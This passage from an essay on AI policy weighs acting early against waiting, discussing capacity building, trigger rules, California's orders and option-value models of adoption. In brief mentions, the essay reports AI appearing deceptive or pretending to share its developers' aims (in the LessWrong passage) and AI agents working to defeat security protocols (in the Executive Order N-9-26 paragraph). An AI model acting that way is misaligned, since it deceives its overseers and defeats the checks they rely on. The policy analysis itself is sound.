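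The argument also holds only if people learn enough before the harm occurs. Ball's experience with SB 1047 gives some support for this, since he learned most of what he wanted to know from a single new model. Other questions may take much longer to answer. For example, it may not be clear whether AI companies will become utilities or monopolies until a monopoly already exists.

### Protected incumbents

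Established companies can often afford rules that would ruin a newcomer. Cochrane explains why AI companies might welcome such rules. A developer may spend $100 billion on a model that is out of date after about six months, and it does not want a rival to build on its ideas more cheaply. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues more broadly that technology laws entrench incumbents and suppress experimentation.

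This harm can exceed the harm of acting late only if the market would stay open to newcomers without the rules. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, give a reason to doubt that it would. The United States never used regulation to address the problems of search engines, app stores, cloud computing and other digital markets on which AI now depends, and Big Tech came to dominate those markets anyway.

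Cochrane's own figures also weaken his argument as it applies to the largest developers. If entry costs $100 billion, a legal duty that costs $100 million to meet adds only 0.1 percent to that cost. The same duty would bankrupt a ten-person company, so the danger is greatest when a rule meant for the largest developers also covers small ones. Cochrane hopes that AI will take over compliance work and allow firms to be smaller. If it does, compliance would become cheaper and regulation would be less of a barrier.

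### State power over speech and research

Cochrane regards chatbots as a means of communication because they pass on knowledge from some people to others, and he thinks requiring prior approval for them would invite censorship. He predicts that an official deciding whether a model is safe would begin by asking it who won the 2020 election, as a Chinese official would ask about Tiananmen Square. In the 2024 essay he wrote that "it is AI regulation, not AI, that threatens democracy", a line Stanford HAI quotes in its summary of the collection.

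Ball has a related worry about enforcement. He thinks governments can make it easy for most developers to behave responsibly, but that ensuring nobody ever builds a dangerous open model would require massive intrusion into private life. He would accept some risk instead. The writer of the newsletter Stratechery, quoted in Reece (2026), goes further and would rather "roll the dice" than have a national or global regime governing intelligence, because "living freely counts for an awful lot as well". That is an honest statement of priorities, but everyone would bear the risk, including people who would prefer safety.

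This may be the most serious of the four harms for a democracy. Voters can repeal a rule that delays products, but a government that controls what AI tells them can influence the elections in which they would remove it. Premature rules would then do permanent damage too, so irreversibility would no longer be an argument only for acting early.

For that to happen, officials would need discretion over what models may say or what scientists may study, and courts and legislatures would have to fail to restrain them. A broad licensing system could give officials that discretion, but a duty to report accidents or to test whether a model can help make a pathogen gives them far less. Private companies can also censor. Cochrane complains that today's chatbots already give only "the party line" on vaccines, yet American companies have no general duty to get a regulator's approval for their models'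 answers.

### Reacting when it happens

The main reply to all these writers is that reacting to problems as they occur works only if the harm is visible, gradual and repairable.

Damage to jobs may be hard to see. Fortune (2026) calls the danger that Brynjolfsson's dashboard tracks "invisible at the headline level". When Bourne raised the decline among young workers, Cochrane replied that graduate hiring fluctuates, that many graduates are badly prepared, and that unemployment was only 4.1 percent. He may be right, but a policy of acting "if and when" harm occurs works only if people agree that it has occurred, and Cochrane explained the first possible case differently.

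His example of gradual harm is aviation. Early aeroplanes were dangerous, yet no regulator told Orville Wright how to set his flaps, and people solved the safety problems as they met them. But a plane crash kills a limited number of people, and investigators can study the wreckage before the next one. A company can release an AI model to millions of users in a day, with the same flaw in every copy. Ball expects events to become faster and more intense once transformative AI exists, but he expects lawsuits in 2030 to move no faster than they do now. That is a problem for *Law Proofing the Future*, which proposes leaving most new problems to the common law (general rules, such as those on negligence, that judges adapt case by case). Ball concedes that insurance and liability may not deal efficiently with very rare catastrophes.

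On whether the harm can be repaired, Cochrane mainly offers the reassurance that "our children and grandchildren" will be better off, which is little help to a worker who loses a career at fifty. Some steps cannot be reversed at all. Once a developer has published a model for download, for example, nobody can recall all the copies. This matters for Ball's hopes for open source, because a law that permits such releases is easy to change, but changing it would not undo the releases already made. Leaving them unregulated is therefore not obviously the cautious choice by Collingridge's standard.

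A reader of Ball's essay asked whether conservatism also locks society into a damaging path, "inaction during a critical window". The reader pointed out that lawmakers may learn which policies are wise just as it becomes harder to pass them. Ball's own forecast supports the objection. He predicts coarser politics and a populist backlash, and he thinks capital will defeat the industrial-era nation state in a contest over the governance of AI. A government that waited for the problem to take shape might then have lost the power to respond. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late when it comes to AI* (2026) accepts that slowing innovation will be hard, practically and politically, but still calls it the right decision.

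The best answer from those who favor waiting is prof serious's proposal for an observatory with access to company data, reports of accidents and near misses, and enough experts to interpret them. It would directly alert authorities who could quickly order changes to a system or restrict a particular use. Evidence from tests and near misses could then prompt action before anyone was hurt. In his rewrite of the July statement, Andrew McAfee similarly asks for "the capabilities needed to respond quickly and effectively". But an observatory needs a budget, trained staff and a legal right to the data before the first warning arrives, so a government that intends to react must also start preparing early.

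## The view that governments should build capacity now and hold back binding rules

A government that distrusts early rules as much as Ball does can still do a lot to prepare before writing any. Christoph Winter, who directs the research institute LawAI, and Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow there, propose a strategy for this in *Radical Optionality* (2026). They want governments to avoid overregulating AI for now while quickly building the ability to regulate it well, so that elected leaders have as many good options as possible if transformative AI arrives.

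### Four assumptions

Winter and Bullock think the case is compelling for anyone who accepts four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how society should handle them.
3. A technology that powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
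4. The institutions for that oversight take years to build, so governments cannot wait until transformative AI exists.

They leave the first assumption for others to defend. The second assumption separates them from people who want detailed rules now. As a warning, they cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress passed to deal with home taping but which personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. The US government's hands-off treatment of the early internet looks better in hindsight.

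The third assumption is their answer to free-market economists. They accept much of the libertarian complaint about nuclear power, and think overregulating it has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution. But hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. If AI becomes comparably important in war, governments will regulate it whatever economists advise, and those that haven't prepared will do it badly. Anyone who fears clumsy regulation therefore has a reason to want competent regulators. The argument is less persuasive for job losses, which pose no obvious threat comparable to nuclear weapons.

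### What a government would build

Many of the measures would give the government information. Transparency laws require companies to publish facts about their models, which outside researchers can check, but companies cannot publish trade secrets without losing them. Under reporting duties, companies send the sensitive material to a government office instead. The Biden administration proposed such a duty, and Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Winter and Bullock would add independent audits once reporting works.

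Employees may know what a company has left out of its reports. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess or manage such risks. A bipartisan federal bill would protect employees who tell the appropriate agency about a substantial and specific danger, even if their company has broken no law. Winter and Bullock favour the bill because few laws cover AI, and a company could therefore release a dangerous model legally.

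They want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the American government, a basis in law, more money and a wider mandate. Its British counterpart has roughly ten times its funding. They consider recruitment the most important task, and suggest a reserve corps of private experts the government could call on in an emergency.

They also want definitions that an agency can update. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. The legislature would have needed a new bill to change the threshold, whereas an agency could have revised its own definition much faster.

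Another measure is to protect model weights, the numbers produced by training, because anyone who has them can run the model. A government that discovers a dangerous ability before release can ask the developer to wait, but a delay achieves little if a foreign power has already stolen the weights. Winter and Bullock propose detailed federal security standards, which would be voluntary, but companies would have to meet them to win government grants and contracts.

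The same reasoning leads them to oppose a deregulatory measure, because forbidding rules can also close off a legislature's options. In 2025 Congress considered a clause that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for up to ten years, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so it probably would not have reversed the ban, or replaced the state laws with federal ones, any time soon.

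### Who pays

Winter and Bullock claim that these measures would cost taxpayers money but hardly slow innovation. This is plausible for an occasional email but less so for audits, which they admit are somewhat more burdensome. They also concede that badly drafted whistleblower laws could help employees steal trade secrets.

A less obvious drawback of updatable definitions is that they can leave start-ups unsure whether a law will cover them. Earlier versions of SB 1047 had such a definition, and Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the $100 million threshold to assure start-ups that the law would not apply to them. If an agency can change the definition at any time, investors may hold back before it has changed anything. The general claim holds largely because the authors chose measures that fit it. LawAI acknowledges in its announcement of *Radical Optionality* (2026) that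 some other safety measures do hinder innovation.

Since the main cost is money, the essay recommends spending "an almost unlimited amount" of it. Winter and Bullock argue that even if a measure has a 95 percent chance of being a waste, a 5 percent chance of some good effect on the most important invention in history would justify the cost a thousand times over.

A measure with a 1-in-20 chance of working breaks even if its benefit, when it works, is 20 times its cost. To be worth a thousand times its cost, it needs a benefit of 20,000 times its cost. For a testing agency that costs $100 million, those benefits are $2 billion and $2 trillion. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) quotes an estimate that Covid-19 reduced economic output by $13.8 trillion. The agency would break even if, when it worked, it averted about one seven-thousandth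 of such a loss, but it would have to avert about a seventh to be worth a thousand times its cost. A $100 billion programme with the same odds would have to avert about a seventh just to break even.

The 5 percent must also account for the chance that transformative AI does not come. If that chance is 80 percent, a measure with a 5 percent chance of helping when AI does come has a 1 percent chance of helping overall, so its benefit has to be at least 100 times its cost.

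The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that failed measures only waste resources. A database of company secrets could leak, or a bad test could convince officials that a dangerous model is safe. If such harm were as likely and as large as the benefit, the two would cancel out, leaving only the expense. Winter and Bullock tell governments to avoid counterproductive measures, but the 95 percent argument doesn't help governments recognise them or choose between measures that compete for the same few experts. The argument supports generous budgets for testing and reporting, which are cheap, but it is a weak reason to ignore cost.

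### Rules that wait for an event

*Radical Optionality* does not specify when a government should stop waiting. It supports substantive regulation if the need becomes clear, but Korinek objected that certainty arrives too late. Trigger rules, which Winter and Bullock briefly recommend, are meant to settle the timing in advance.

In 2023, Karnofsky helped develop a version for AI companies, known as if-then commitments. If a model has a specified ability, the developer must delay its release or further development until specified safeguards are in place. In his main example, the ability is advising an attacker on how to make and release a weapon of mass destruction. He imagines an attacker with a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no relevant expertise. A model has this ability if its help gives such a person a substantial chance of success, for instance more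 than 10 percent. The developer may then release the model only in a form from which determined users reliably fail to get such advice, and must store its weights where terrorists are very unlikely to obtain them.

People can accept this commitment even if they disagree about timelines. Those who expect the ability next year also expect the safeguards next year, while those who think the ability will never come expect to pay for little beyond the tests.

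Testing for the ability is the hard part, because nobody can ask volunteers to build a real weapon. Testers instead use harmless substitutes or quiz the model on biology and chemistry. A model that fails an easy quiz probably can't give dangerous advice, but passing doesn't show that it can. Karnofsky therefore suggests applying the safeguards once tests show that a model is close to having the ability. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six abilities that could serve as triggers.

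A company that makes a voluntary commitment can also drop it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists commitments people might have made in 2020, such as a promise to pause if an AI appeared deceptive or pretended to share its developers' aims. AI has since done or nearly done the things on the list, and development has continued. Perhaps people loosen their conditions for pausing as AI gets closer to meeting them. Or perhaps a rule written in 2020 would have required a pause at the wrong time, because its writers could only guess what such behaviour would look like or how much harm it would do. In either case, a law would have forced the pause.

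Martin Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, makes a broader proposal in *Adaptive AI Laws*, published in the online Digest of the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology. He wants legislatures to pass branching laws that respond to AI's effects on society as well as to its abilities. If job losses mounted, extra unemployment benefits, higher taxes on the rich or a universal wage would begin automatically. If AI created jobs, other laws would bring better sick leave and fewer corporate subsidies. Taxes could also rise gradually with inequality. Companies would know in advance which rules to expect. Unlike the voluntary commitments, the laws would apply to every developer and carry penalties.

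Skladany hopes such laws could cover a comprehensive set of paths. But legislators would have to imagine each path before writing a law for it, and Winter and Bullock think governments are bad at that kind of forecasting. Karnofsky says if-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents, where it may be best to notice the trend and react. Job losses usually build up in small steps too.

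### A benefit trigger at work

Suppose a state normally pays unemployment benefits for 26 weeks, and its legislature passes a law that adds another 26 for people who lose jobs in occupations highly exposed to AI. The extra weeks become available when new claims from those occupations, averaged over three months, exceed their usual level by more than 20 percent. The data for such a law exist. The California Policy Lab's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tool Linking AI Exposure to Unemployment Insurance Trends* describes a tracker that matches unemployment claims to each occupation's exposure to AI.

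The trigger will lag. If claims jump by 30 percent in January and stay there, the three-month average is up by 10 percent in January, 20 percent in February and 30 percent in March. The extra weeks begin only in April, when the March figures come out. Someone dismissed in January loses nothing, because their benefits last until July, but someone dismissed the previous September who was still looking for work when the jobs disappeared runs out in March. A one-month average would react sooner, but a single bad month could set it off.

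The trigger may also measure the wrong thing. When California launched its tracker in June 2026, the data showed no statewide rise in claims from exposed occupations but a sustained rise in the San Francisco Bay Area (Governor of California, *California becomes the first state to launch a tool*, 2026). If the Bay Area produced a quarter of these claims and they rose 40 percent there but nowhere else, the statewide figure would rise only 10 percent and nobody would get the extra weeks. Graduates who had never been hired would not appear in the data, because unemployment insurance generally requires previous earnings. A recession unrelated to AI could also set off the trigger.

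Other measures lead to different conclusions. Mondaq's *Bracing for Impact* reports that employers cite AI as the main or only reason for more than a quarter of recent layoffs, so a trigger based on employers' statements might already have fired. But research by the companies Ramp and Revelio, reported by Semafor, found that the heaviest adopters of AI had increased hiring.

Employers' statements would also be the easiest measure to manipulate. Under SB 951, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, California employers must disclose when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. If those disclosures could trigger a tax on employers, a company would have a reason to blame weak sales instead, or to dismiss people in groups too small to count. Governments could also manipulate the measure, because researchers disagree about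 which jobs are exposed to AI. A state short of money could reclassify an occupation just before the threshold is reached.

Better design can reduce these faults. The law could use regional figures and add a measure of hiring among young workers. If benefits grew by a week for each percentage point instead of doubling at 20 percent, nobody would gain much by shifting the figure slightly. Someone with no stake in the result should do the measuring, and Esmer and Ozel (2026) argue in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* for a standardised and independently verified system to track AI's harms. A flawed benefit trigger leaves some people short of money for a few months or pays others too long, and the legislature can amend it. Missing the trigger for a model that can help build a weapon could do permanent harm, so Karnofsky's buffer matters more there.

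### Preparing everyone else

Winter and Bullock mostly want to strengthen the officials who would oversee AI developers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) are more concerned with the institutions that have to adapt to AI. Their essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announces a research organisation called STABL and builds on the Knight First Amendment Institute's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet.

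Kapoor and colleagues sort opinion by whether people take seriously AI's power to transform society, the obstacles that slow its effects, or both. Many AI executives take only the power seriously, and expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. Some of the industry's fiercest critics share that expectation, so they concentrate on slowing the technology. Defenders of existing professions and rules take only the obstacles seriously. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously. They expect AI's abilities to improve quickly, but think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change.

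Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well find drugs faster, but clinical trials take years. The researchers ask how to make trials faster and more efficient rather than accepting the delay, as a defender of the status quo might. Preparation in their sense can therefore mean loosening a rule, which Ball would welcome.

They want many kinds of defence against the risks, and they call resilience the most neglected. Resilience is a society's ability to withstand and recover from a harm, whatever caused it. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want safety to depend on keeping such models scarce or well behaved. By contrast, Winter and Bullock's plan to secure model weights is most useful if only a few actors have dangerous models. As an example of what resilience could add, Karnofsky notes that strict controls on DNA synthesis and other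 key materials might prevent someone from making a biological weapon even with expert advice.

Resilience also helps against dangers other than AI. But slow institutions protect society only from changes that depend on them. A hospital may need ten years to reorganise around AI, but a criminal can use a capable model without anyone's permission. And if organisations adapt faster than Kapoor and colleagues expect, the disruption could arrive before the reforms.

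### California's order

Governor Newsom signed California's *Executive Order N-6-26* (2026), on AI and work, on 21 May 2026. Most of its 14 directives require agencies to gather information. Within 90 days, agencies had to review research on AI and jobs, including possible early warning signs, and launch a dashboard. Within 180 days, the state's labour agency had to recommend changes to the law on advance notice of mass layoffs, and review severance pay and other support for displaced workers. Another directive calls for options that might include requiring AI companies to spend part of their revenue on beneficial uses of AI that the market would not fund.

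Supporters see this approach as preparation. *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (Governor of California, 2026) presents the order as a way to spot disruption early and respond faster. A former head of the state's employment department told Axios (2026) that "we just don't know" yet how AI affects jobs, and he wanted a far broader understanding. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg told employers in *Executive Order N-6-26* that the order gives them no immediate new duties, though its reviews will inform future laws.

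Critics focus on those future laws. *The AI Jobs Panic Comes to Sacramento*, from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), jokes about "14 task forces" and objects to "new regulatory infrastructure" for a disruption that research has not found. A lawyer at Littler, which represents employers, told the Daily Journal that the order could lead to de facto severance mandates. A second ICLE piece, *The AI Jobs Panic Is Still Waiting on the Evidence*, repeats that studies so far do not support predictions of dramatic job losses.

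The lack of evidence is a good reason not to impose new duties on employers, but it is also the best argument for a dashboard. ICLE has a stronger case against the directives on severance and company revenue, which require agencies to work on remedies for a harm the state has not yet found.

Events since May partly support the critics. Newsom signed SB 951, which changes the rules on layoff notices, seven weeks before the recommendations on those notices were due on 17 November. On the same day, he signed limits on using AI to fire workers and on its use in patient care. The legislature did not wait for the study, though the agencies were hardly to blame. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* that unions had been pressing Newsom since February to sign a slate of AI bills and had tied their support for any presidential campaign to it.

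On safety, California has stayed closer to the sequence that Winter and Bullock recommend, gathering information first and moving towards binding rules after reports of danger. It began in 2025 with SB 53, which is mainly a transparency law. In September 2026 Newsom signed a law to certify independent organisations that review AI models. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued later that month, cites apparent attempts to use AI to make bioweapons and AI agents that worked to defeat security protocols. In November the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards.

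### Agencies that look for work

Opponents of regulation suspect that every new office will find a reason to regulate. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that regulators with hammers may "hallucinate nails". But they argue that their measures mostly supply information and staff, which are hard to abuse, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies.

California's tracker offers some support for this reply, since the state built it to look for job losses and its first report found no statewide rise. The supervision is less reassuring, because in California the pressure for rules came through elected politicians. An expiry date would be a firmer safeguard. AB 2545, a bill described in a California Assembly analysis, would create a panel on AI and jobs data and dissolve it as soon as it reported. That arrangement suits a single study, but a testing agency that closed after each report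 would keep losing the expertise it was set up to build.

Winter and Bullock are more worried that a government might use new powers to entrench itself or punish opponents, so they do not propose wider emergency powers. They cite a contract dispute in which, in their view, the American government used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime against Anthropic because of its negotiating position.

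### If change comes soon

People who expect transformative AI soon will notice that nothing on Winter and Bullock's list, apart from the trigger rules they mention, would let a government stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. A well-staffed agency could learn of the danger and warn everyone, but still have to wait for a new law. The essay's own assumptions make this worse, because if capacity takes years to build and transformative AI comes in three, the agency may not be ready even to give the warning.

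The best reply combines the proposals. A legislature could pass a narrow trigger rule now, limited to a few catastrophic abilities, and have the new testers decide whether a model has reached the threshold. The rule would restrict nobody until a model did, and the agency would not need to ask for new powers during an emergency. It would still be a binding rule based on a forecast, so Ball's warnings about aiming at the wrong target would apply. Karnofsky himself wrote in 2024 that it was probably too early to prescribe particular commitments by law, though he thought regulation might be practical in about two years.

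Winter and Bullock also argue that even people who want stricter rules should back capacity building for now, because an international ban or a moratorium on data centres has no realistic chance of passing soon. But legislators have limited time and political capital, and some may vote for a testing agency so that they can refuse anything stronger.

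## When waiting pays: comparing the two errors

Ball, Winter and Bullock all expect a government to gain by keeping its choices open. We can use the theory of option value to work out how large that gain is and when it disappears. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) gives the example of an investor who may buy land with gold under it, even though the gold would cost more to mine than it is worth, because the investor can mine it if the cost falls. He uses it to explain why regulators who face an irreversible loss of unknown size should pay something to remain able to prevent it.

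A government that waits to regulate AI can still choose any rule or none, but it may lose the chance to avoid the harm. Acting now preserves that chance but may limit which rules it can choose later. Sunstein calls these two attitudes "wait and learn" and "act, then learn".

### Two irreversibilities

In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (2001), the economist Robert Pindyck worked out how to compare acting too early with acting too late on pollution. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a government adopts a policy if the expected benefits exceed the expected costs. Pindyck argues that the government should also compare adopting the policy today with adopting it next year or in ten years, when people will know more.

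Two kinds of irreversibility affect that choice. Policies have sunk costs, such as the scrubbers a power station has to install, and this favours waiting because nobody gets the money back if the pollution proves harmless. But some pollutants stay in the air or water for decades, so a late policy cannot undo all the damage. That can justify acting now, sometimes even when an ordinary analysis would reject the policy.

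In Pindyck's numerical example, a policy costs $2 billion, none of it recoverable, and ends emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, and 2 percent of the accumulated pollutant disappears annually. At a discount rate of 4 percent, the policy prevents damage worth $2.5 billion, so it would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. In ten years, however, everyone will learn whether the damage per ton is really $10 or $30, which are equally likely, and a government that has waited will adopt the policy only if the damage is $30. Waiting saves an expected $1.330 billion in policy costs and adds an expected $1.243 billion in damage, so it is better by $87 million.

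If only 1 percent of the pollutant disappears each year, the extra damage from waiting rises to $1.492 billion, and acting now is better by $162 million. But greater uncertainty about the damage per ton favors waiting. If the damage will turn out to be either $0 or $40 per ton, with the average unchanged, waiting is better by $341 million even with the longer-lasting pollutant.

This last result is surprising because people usually give uncertainty as a reason for precaution. Pindyck explains it by what he calls a "good news principle". If the news is bad, a government that waited adopts the policy anyway. Waiting helps only if the news is good, because the government has then avoided spending $2 billion needlessly. The better the good news could be, the more valuable waiting is. The principle holds only if the average damage stays the same as the uncertainty grows. Uncertainty about AI often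 involves a small chance of catastrophe, which also raises the average, so it is not a reason to wait in the same way.

Theory alone favours neither acting early nor waiting. Pindyck's *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998) reviews a model by Charles Kolstad in which pollution is permanent. In that model, faster learning is a reason to pollute less at first if the policy has no sunk cost, but if some of the cost is sunk, uncertainty can raise or lower early emissions.

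The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reached a similar conclusion about law. His *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) defends extra precautions against irreversible harm, but warns that such harms sometimes lie on all sides of a problem and that regulation itself may cause them. With AI, one such harm might be the release of a dangerous model that nobody can recall, and another might be the death of a patient before a delayed drug arrives. Sunstein's 2008 essay adds that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in one direction. If an oil project starts five years late, nobody gets the oil when they otherwise would have. Calling a harm irreversible therefore does not settle whether to act. It is more useful to ask how much of each error a government could undo, and what that would take.

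### A worked illustration

This illustration uses invented numbers, not estimates for AI. Suppose a legislature is considering a binding rule against a possible danger. The rule costs K1 in the first period, before anyone knows whether the danger is real, and K2 afterwards. If the danger is real, the rule prevents harm H.

A legislature that waits learns at the end of the first period whether the danger is real, and passes the rule only if it is. By then it is too late to prevent a share r of the harm. A legislature that acts at once may discover that the danger was a false alarm and try to repeal the rule, but a share s of K2 persists, perhaps because companies have designed their products around the rule. The share r measures how irreversible the harm is, and s does the same for the rule.

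If the danger is real, acting now costs K1 + K2, and waiting costs K2 + rH. If it is a false alarm, acting now costs K1 + sK2, and waiting costs nothing. Acting now is cheaper on average when the probability of the danger, p, satisfies

p > (K1 + sK2) / (rH + sK2)

The right-hand side is the threshold, which equals the cost of a false alarm, K1 + sK2, divided by the sum of that cost and the net cost of being late, rH − K1. The threshold is 50 percent when the two errors cost the same and 10 percent when being late costs nine times as much as a false alarm.

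With K1 = 1, K2 = 10 and H = 100, the thresholds are:

| | Rule easy to undo (s = 0.2) | Rule hard to undo (s = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| **Waiting loses half of H (r = 0.5)** | 5.8% | 16.9% |
| **Waiting loses a tenth of H (r = 0.1)** | 25% | 52.6% |

Two legislators who both put the danger at 20 percent could reasonably vote in opposite ways. At that probability, acting now is right in both cells of the top row and wrong in both cells of the bottom row, so they would be disagreeing about whether a late start can be made up for. At 10 percent, a legislator who expects waiting to lose half of H should vote for a rule that is easy to repeal and against one that is not. Some arguments that appear to be about the likelihood of transformative AI may therefore be about r or s.

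A legislator using the formula needs to know only whether p is above the 5.8 percent threshold, not whether it is 15 percent or 40. Collingridge's objection that supplying probabilities under ignorance only hides the ignorance is stronger when the plausible range for p includes the threshold.

Suppose the government can build capacity, such as a testing agency, at a cost of 0.2. The agency lets the government respond faster, which reduces r from 0.5 to 0.2. This saves 30 if the danger is real, so the agency is worth having whenever the probability of danger exceeds 0.2/30, or about 0.7 percent. Once the agency exists, being late does less damage, so the threshold for passing a hard-to-undo rule at once rises from 16.9 to 34.5 percent.

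At a probability of 20 percent, waiting without the agency costs 12 on average, passing the rule now costs 10.2, and building the agency and then waiting costs 6.2. This illustrates Winter and Bullock's case, which depends on the agency working well. If the agency reduced r only to 0.45, it would still be worth its cost at probabilities above 4 percent, but at 20 percent, building it and waiting would cost 11.2, more than passing the rule now.

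Economists have studied a similar choice in business. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares three ways a company can respond to rapid progress in AI: deploy it across the business, run a limited pilot, or wait. A company that waits commits no money but learns nothing about how AI would work in its own organisation, while a pilot provides that knowledge without a full commitment. The paper also repeats a warning by the management scholars Adner and Levinthal that a decision one could make later is not always a real option. It is one only if the decision-maker has a credible right to act later, a limited loss in the meantime and a meaningful choice at the end. A legislature that expects to be deadlocked in five years does not meet the first condition, and one facing an unlimited catastrophe does not meet the second.

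The illustration assumes that the rule prevents all 100 units of harm. If it prevented only 40, because legislators aimed at the wrong target or the rest of the harm came from abroad, the threshold in the top right-hand cell would rise from 16.9 to 34.5 percent. Ball's and Cochrane's doubts about early rules therefore matter even to someone who thinks the danger is fairly likely.

It also assumes that waiting reveals whether the danger is real. Suppose instead that the legislature learns nothing during the first period. Passing the rule now then costs 11 whether or not the danger is real, because nobody discovers a false alarm, and never passing it costs 100p on average. The legislature should therefore pass the rule now if p exceeds 11 percent and otherwise never pass it. Passing the same rule later is never the best choice, because delay saves only K1 and loses part of H.

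With full learning, the threshold in the bottom right-hand cell is 52.6 percent, so a legislature that expects to learn everything can wait even at 50 percent, while one that expects to learn nothing should act at 11 percent. Learning can also favour action. In the top left-hand cell, it lowers the threshold from 11 to 5.8 percent, because the legislature can act now and repeal most of the rule if acting proves to be a mistake.

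### Learning as time passes

How fast people learn matters only relative to how fast the damage grows. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes a climate version of the problem as an exercise and concludes that waiting can be best when learning is fast and the climate changes slowly. Slow learning and a risk of sudden tipping points favour early action.

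*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) presented the first economic model to apply this reasoning to how fast an economy should adopt AI. In the model, each of many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may carry a hidden danger. If it does, a disaster will strike at some unknown date, and from then on every sector using the technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become. Some of these sectors cannot switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools, for instance, might be unable to stop using language models even after it was clear that pupils were learning less.

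Nobody knows at the start whether the danger exists, but each year without a disaster makes it less likely. A planner who wants the most output for society, after subtracting damage, has to decide when each sector should switch. In the simplest case, where the two technologies would be equally useful if they were of equal quality, a sector should switch when

Qn − Qo > μλη × [Qo/(ρ − go) + (δ − 1)Qn/(ρ − gn)]

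The left-hand side is what the sector gains this year by using the new technology (output Qn) instead of the old one (output Qo). The right-hand side is this year's chance of becoming trapped, multiplied by the loss that would follow. That chance has three parts: the current probability that the danger exists (μ), the yearly rate at which a disaster arrives if it does (λ), and the probability that the sector cannot switch back (η). The loss is the old technology's output, which the sector gives up for good, plus the amount by which damage exceeds the new technology's output. Damage is δ times the new technology's output, which grows at rate gn, while the old technology's output grows at rate go. Dividing by the discount rate ρ minus the growth rate converts a growing yearly loss into a present value.

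Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an initial 20 percent probability that the danger exists. If it does, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average and causes damage worth one to five times a sector's output. Half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year, the discount rate is 4 percent, and both technologies start out equally good.

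By Bayes's rule, the probability of danger falls from 20 percent to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3 percent after 40 years. The new technology should take about 40 years to reach every sector if it improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent.

Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why society should adopt a technology more slowly if it improves faster. First, its misuse could do more harm, because the potential harm grows with the technology's capabilities. Second, when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. A permanent loss that grows with the technology is worth about 71 times its first-year value at the lower of their two growth rates and about 500 times at the higher.

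The size of that jump is also a reason for caution. The second figure is so large because 3.8 percent is very close to the 4 percent discount rate, and as the two rates converge, optimal adoption in the model falls almost to zero. The result does not apply to every sector or every year. With the example's numbers, the switching condition implies that the first sectors should adopt the faster-improving technology after about 9 years and the slower-improving one after about 18. Only the later, more dangerous sectors should wait longer for the faster-improving technology. Acemoglu and Lensman also acknowledge that faster growth may favour faster adoption where a sector would still use the technology after a disaster.

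Unregulated companies switch to the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it causes. For example, a social media platform may profit from disinformation that harms democracy. The ideal remedy is a separate tax for each sector, but a government would need very detailed information to set it. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a cruder alternative: let low-risk sectors use the technology freely and bar the most dangerous ones from using it until a set date. They call this a regulatory sandbox, though it is closer to a temporary ban than to the supervised trials in the European Union's AI Act.

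The model leaves out several things that would favour faster adoption. In the model, the new technology improves at the same rate even while nobody uses it, whereas real AI companies fund research partly from sales and learn from their customers. Regulations that prevent misuse could also make early adoption safe, a point acknowledged in the paper's conclusion. The model has only one economy, so no rival adopts the technology first. The planner also learns about the danger at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does.

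### Learning through use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Joshua Gans (2024) rejects the last of these assumptions. He calls what Acemoglu and Lensman describe "lab learning", because people find out about the danger without using the technology in the real world, and he asks what happens if they have to use it to find out.

His model has two periods. Each unit of AI adoption brings a benefit b and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage d. The more people adopt AI in the first period, the more likely any harm is to become apparent before the second. If society can reverse adoption, it stops using AI if it sees harm and continues with more confidence if it doesn't.

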